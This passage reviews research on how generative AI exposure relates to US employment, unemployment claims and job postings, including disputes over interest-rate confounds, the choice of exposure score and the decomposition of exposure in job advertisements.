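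Studies of unemployment find much less evidence of harm to exposed workers. In *AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)*, a study for the Economic Innovation Group, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) sorted US workers by the AIOE, the ability-based index. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.94 points in the least exposed fifth. Exposed workers also weren't leaving the labor force or moving to less exposed occupations more often than before.

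Massenkoff and McCrory used Anthropic's observed exposure, which counts only tasks that people already bring to Claude. They found no significant change in unemployment among exposed workers relative to unexposed ones. They estimated that their design could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point. Unemployment in the most exposed quarter of workers was about 3 percent, so the study could have missed an increase of almost a third.

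The rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in exposed occupations was 14 percent lower than in 2022, a sign of weaker hiring, although the estimate is barely statistically significant. This is consistent with the payroll data and may explain why the unemployment figures show little change. A survey records an unemployed person's last occupation, so a graduate who has never had a job has no occupation and no exposure score. Other young people who aren't hired go back to school or accept different work. Openings for young people can therefore decline with little effect on the unemployment rate of exposed occupations.

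Frank and colleagues studied monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025. Claims are usually less common in exposed occupations than in others, but the gap began to shrink in early 2022. Unemployment risk in the most exposed occupations started rising months before ChatGPT's release and leveled off afterwards. The claims data identify only 22 broad occupational groups, so the researchers gave each group the simple average of its occupations' scores. Lawyers and paralegals are in the same group, so their claims can't be compared even with more detailed scores.

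People who have never worked can't usually claim unemployment insurance, so Frank and colleagues also followed graduates through 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had, and this decline also began before ChatGPT. They were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs generally, which looks more like a weak market for graduates than a problem specific to exposed work.

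Job postings show similar timing. Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor-Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, combines Anthropic's score with postings from the data company Lightcast. Postings for exposed occupations began to fall behind before 2022, and the gap stabilized after 2023. Junior and senior postings in these occupations moved roughly in parallel, which seems to contradict the payroll study.

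The contradiction may be smaller than it looks, because Lightcast labels a posting as junior or senior only if the text makes this clear. In a sample of 9.4 million Lightcast postings drawn by other researchers, 87 percent had neither label. Most jobs that a 23-year-old might get could easily be among the unlabeled postings, so parallel trends in the labeled junior and senior postings don't rule out a decline in hiring of young workers.

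Other results are mixed. In Texas, existing firms with more exposed jobs had cut job postings by 8 to 9 percent by early 2026, according to the Dallas Fed. But *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, compared with a weighted mix of less exposed ones.

### The dispute over interest rates

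The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Frank and colleagues tested whether the higher rates could explain the rise in claims. They found a large effect of exposure after the launch when their model left out the interest rate. Once they let exposed occupations respond differently to the rate, the terms for exposure after ChatGPT added less than 0.001 to the share of variation explained.

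Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) argue in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates do not explain the drop in entry-level hiring well. In their August paper, controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates narrows the gap between the most and least exposed young workers only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points.

The payroll study measures sensitivity to interest rates using rate changes before 2020. Its measure is highest for work such as construction, so it may miss what happened to office jobs in 2022. The test by Frank and colleagues has the opposite problem because it attributes to interest rates anything that affected exposed jobs while rates were high, which could include AI.

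Later data support the payroll study on one point. The gap among young workers kept widening after interest rates had stabilized and begun to fall, which is not what a temporary interest-rate shock would produce. But young workers' employment in exposed jobs had also boomed early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs by mid-2020. It has since lost about 30. The researchers themselves count 13 of those 30 points as a reversal of the boom. The other 17 are harder to dismiss, but they may have causes other than AI.

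### When another score changes the result

Equitable Growth links the mix of positive, negative and neutral findings to differences in how researchers calculate exposure scores. Three of the studies tried several scores, so it's possible to check whether their findings change with the score.

| Study | Main score | Results with other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | GPT-4's β | Employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by 10 to 13% under five other scores |
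| Eckhardt and Goldschlag | AIOE | Two of the five scores tested show slightly higher unemployment for exposed workers, by 0.2 and 0.3 points |
| Frank and colleagues | Scores by Eloundou and colleagues | The rise in claims shows the same pattern under several other scores, including one based on Claude use |

Using the same score, GPT-4's β, one study finds a 19 percent shortfall in young workers' employment and another finds a rise of only 0.2 points in unemployment. The choice of score therefore doesn't explain the main disagreement. The studies measure different outcomes for different groups of workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the payroll sample, so even an 18-point gap among them would add less than 2 points to the gap among all workers.

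The choice of exposure score matters more when effects are small. Eckhardt and Goldschlag detected a rise in unemployment with only two scores, both based on ratings by language models. They found no rise with the human ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which use the same rubric as GPT-4's ratings.

Agreement between scores can also be weaker evidence than it seems. One of the five alternative scores in the payroll study is the older measure of suitability for machine learning, which was almost unrelated to AI use in the survey by Bick and colleagues. If the occupations that such a score rates as highly exposed show a similar decline in employment, the decline may have more to do with something else they share than with AI use.

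In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three recent language models rate the same tasks with the same rubric. Mean exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models. Estimates of effects on individual workers based on these ratings varied in size by a factor of 2.4. Estimates for US counties ranged from significantly negative to positive but insignificant, depending on the model.

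Part of the variation in the size of *b* may come from differences in units. If one model's scores are half as large as another's, *b* is twice as large, but the predicted difference between any two occupations is the same. Sorting occupations into five equal groups avoids this problem. A change of sign is more serious because a difference in units can't produce it. Yin and her co-authors recommend that studies report results from several models, according to Northwestern's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*.

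### AI exposure or cognitive work

All these scores could share the flaw of partly measuring how much cognitive ability an occupation requires. In a single-author working paper, Rai compared exposure scores with an index of the cognitive abilities that 773 occupations require. The correlation is 0.85 for the AIOE and 0.70 for GPT-4's ratings. Both scores rise with wages, but once Rai controls for cognitive content, higher scores are associated with lower wages.

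Language models do cognitive work, so a valid measure of exposure to them should be higher in cognitive occupations. The correlation between exposure scores and cognitive work therefore doesn't alone show that the scores are wrong. The objection is that occupations with high and low scores differ in too many other ways for a comparison of their employment to isolate the effect of AI.

Controlling for cognitive content is the obvious answer, but it discards much of the information in the score. If the score and the control have a correlation of *r*, the standard error of the estimate grows, other things equal, by a factor of

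1/√(1 − *r*<sup>2</sup>)

Controlling for the cognitive content of occupations makes the estimated effect of AI exposure less precise. Other things equal, the standard error grows by a factor of 1.9 if exposure and cognitive content have a correlation of 0.85, and by a factor of 1.4 if the correlation is 0.70. The control may also remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure. If AI reduces employment mainly in cognitive work, a comparison of occupations with equal cognitive content will miss most of the reduction.

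Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran into both problems when they controlled for the share of workers with a college degree. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers fell from 17.9 to 9.1 percentage points, and the standard error rose from 3.6 to 5.3. The smaller estimate is consistent with no effect, but also with one as large as the original. They treat the two estimates as a range. The higher estimate is better if education mostly indicates work that AI can do, and the lower one is better if graduates had separate troubles, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Occupation scores can't distinguish between these two explanations.

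Comparing age groups gives a more useful answer to Rai. Accountants aged 24 and 38 have the same score and do similarly cognitive work, but only the younger group fell behind. A general slump in office work should have affected both groups, though perhaps not equally, because young people depend on new hiring and any hiring freeze would hurt them more.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared types of AI use by entering automated, augmentative and total use of Claude into one regression. Employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of automated use, but had no clear relationship with augmentative use. A general decline in cognitive jobs would not easily explain this difference. The distinction between automated and augmentative use comes from data on individual tasks and could not have come from an index of abilities.

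A score that doesn't follow cognitive content would also help test Rai's objection. Webb's patent-based score has a correlation of only 0.13 with Rai's cognitive index, and Eckhardt and Goldschlag detected no relative rise in unemployment when they used it. The payroll study didn't include it among its alternative scores. If the gap among young workers disappeared under Webb's score, Rai's objection would be stronger, although the patents cover much more than language models.

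Researchers can also compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) finds slower employment growth in the most exposed occupations but continued growth at firms that have adopted AI, with the gains concentrated in senior roles. But growing firms may be more willing to try new technology, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

### Scoring individual job advertisements

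None of these designs can detect a change in what an occupation's workers do. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, instead gave each job advertisement its own score. They drew their sample of 9.4 million advertisements from more than 188 million US postings dated January 2021 to June 2025.

One language model extracted 3 to 10 tasks from each advertisement. A second labeled each task as unexposed, directly exposed or tool-dependent, using a version of the 2023 rubric. Tasks that require specialized skills count twice as much as those that require common ones. In an advertisement for a senior technical consultant, for example, seven tasks are specialized and one is common, so the weights add up to 15. Two of the specialized tasks are tool-dependent and everything else is directly exposed. With the usual half credit, the score is

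11/15 + 0.5 × 4/15 = 0.87

Average exposure across all postings rose to 0.415 in early 2022, fell to 0.378 during 2023 and then partly recovered. The second model applied the same standard to old and new postings, so these changes come from the postings and not from improvements in AI.

To separate shifts between jobs from changes within them, the researchers grouped postings by occupation, industry and seniority. If *w*<sub>c</sub> is a group's share of postings and *E*<sub>c</sub> its average exposure, the change in overall exposure since 2021 is the sum of three parts:

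- the shift between groups, Σ<sub>c</sub> Δ*w*<sub>c</sub> · *E*<sub>c</sub>
- the change within groups, Σ<sub>c</sub> *w*<sub>c</sub> · Δ*E*<sub>c</sub>
- the interaction, Σ<sub>c</sub> Δ*w*<sub>c</sub> · Δ*E*<sub>c</sub>

Here Δ means the change since 2021, and *w*<sub>c</sub> and *E*<sub>c</sub> are the 2021 values. An invented example has two groups.

| Group | Share, 2021 | Exposure, 2021 | Share, later | Exposure, later |
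|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.8 | 40% | 0.7 |
| B | 50% | 0.2 | 60% | 0.2 |

Average exposure falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The shift between groups contributes −0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.06. The change within groups contributes 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05, and the interaction adds (−0.1) × (−0.1) = 0.01. A study with fixed scores would measure only the shift between groups and report a fall of 0.06.

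In the real data, from the third quarter of 2023 onward, shifts between groups accounted for 52 percent of the decline in exposure, changes within groups for 39.5 percent and the interaction for 8.5 percent. Fixed scores would therefore have missed almost half of the decline. Shifts between groups accounted for 71 percent of the change in senior postings, while all three components contributed to the change in junior postings.

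Some of the change within groups may not reflect a change in anyone's work. If law firms advertise for more immigration paralegals and fewer litigation paralegals, the average task list changes even though neither job has changed. Employers also rewrite advertisements without changing the job, and some presumably now use AI to write them. Advertisements also describe only the jobs that firms want to fill, so they don't show how existing employees' work has changed.

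The study also has no comparison group, so it is hard to attribute the decline to AI. Exposure peaked in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, much as it did in Frank and colleagues' data. It fell by less than 0.04 from peak to trough, on a scale from 0 to 1. The study does show that the wording of advertisements for similar jobs can change within two or three years, faster than O\*NET updates its task lists.

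Shifts between occupations still account for most of the fall in exposure. In a second analysis, observable characteristics such as occupation, industry and location explained about two-thirds of the fall between the periods before and after ChatGPT's release. Shifts between occupations made up about 90 percent of that explained part, or roughly 60 percent of the total fall. These shifts accounted for an even larger share in the British index for individual jobs, which uses much broader descriptions of work.

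### Changing tasks in earlier decades

The spread of computers is a precedent for AI. Atalay and colleagues measured the tasks in newspaper job advertisements from 1960 to 2000 and found that changes within occupations contributed at least as much to the decline of routine work as shifts between occupations. This fits the results of Autor, Levy and Murnane for much of the same period.

Those changes took four decades, and the evidence on generative AI covers less than four years. The precedent shows why a stable number of workers in an exposed occupation is weak evidence that AI hasn't affected the occupation, but it doesn't show that the recent changes in advertisements will last or that AI caused them. To look for such effects, researchers could link scored advertisements to the payroll records of the firms that placed them, then check whether firms that rewrote their entry-level jobs also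 hired fewer 22- to 25-year-olds, or hired the same number to do different work.
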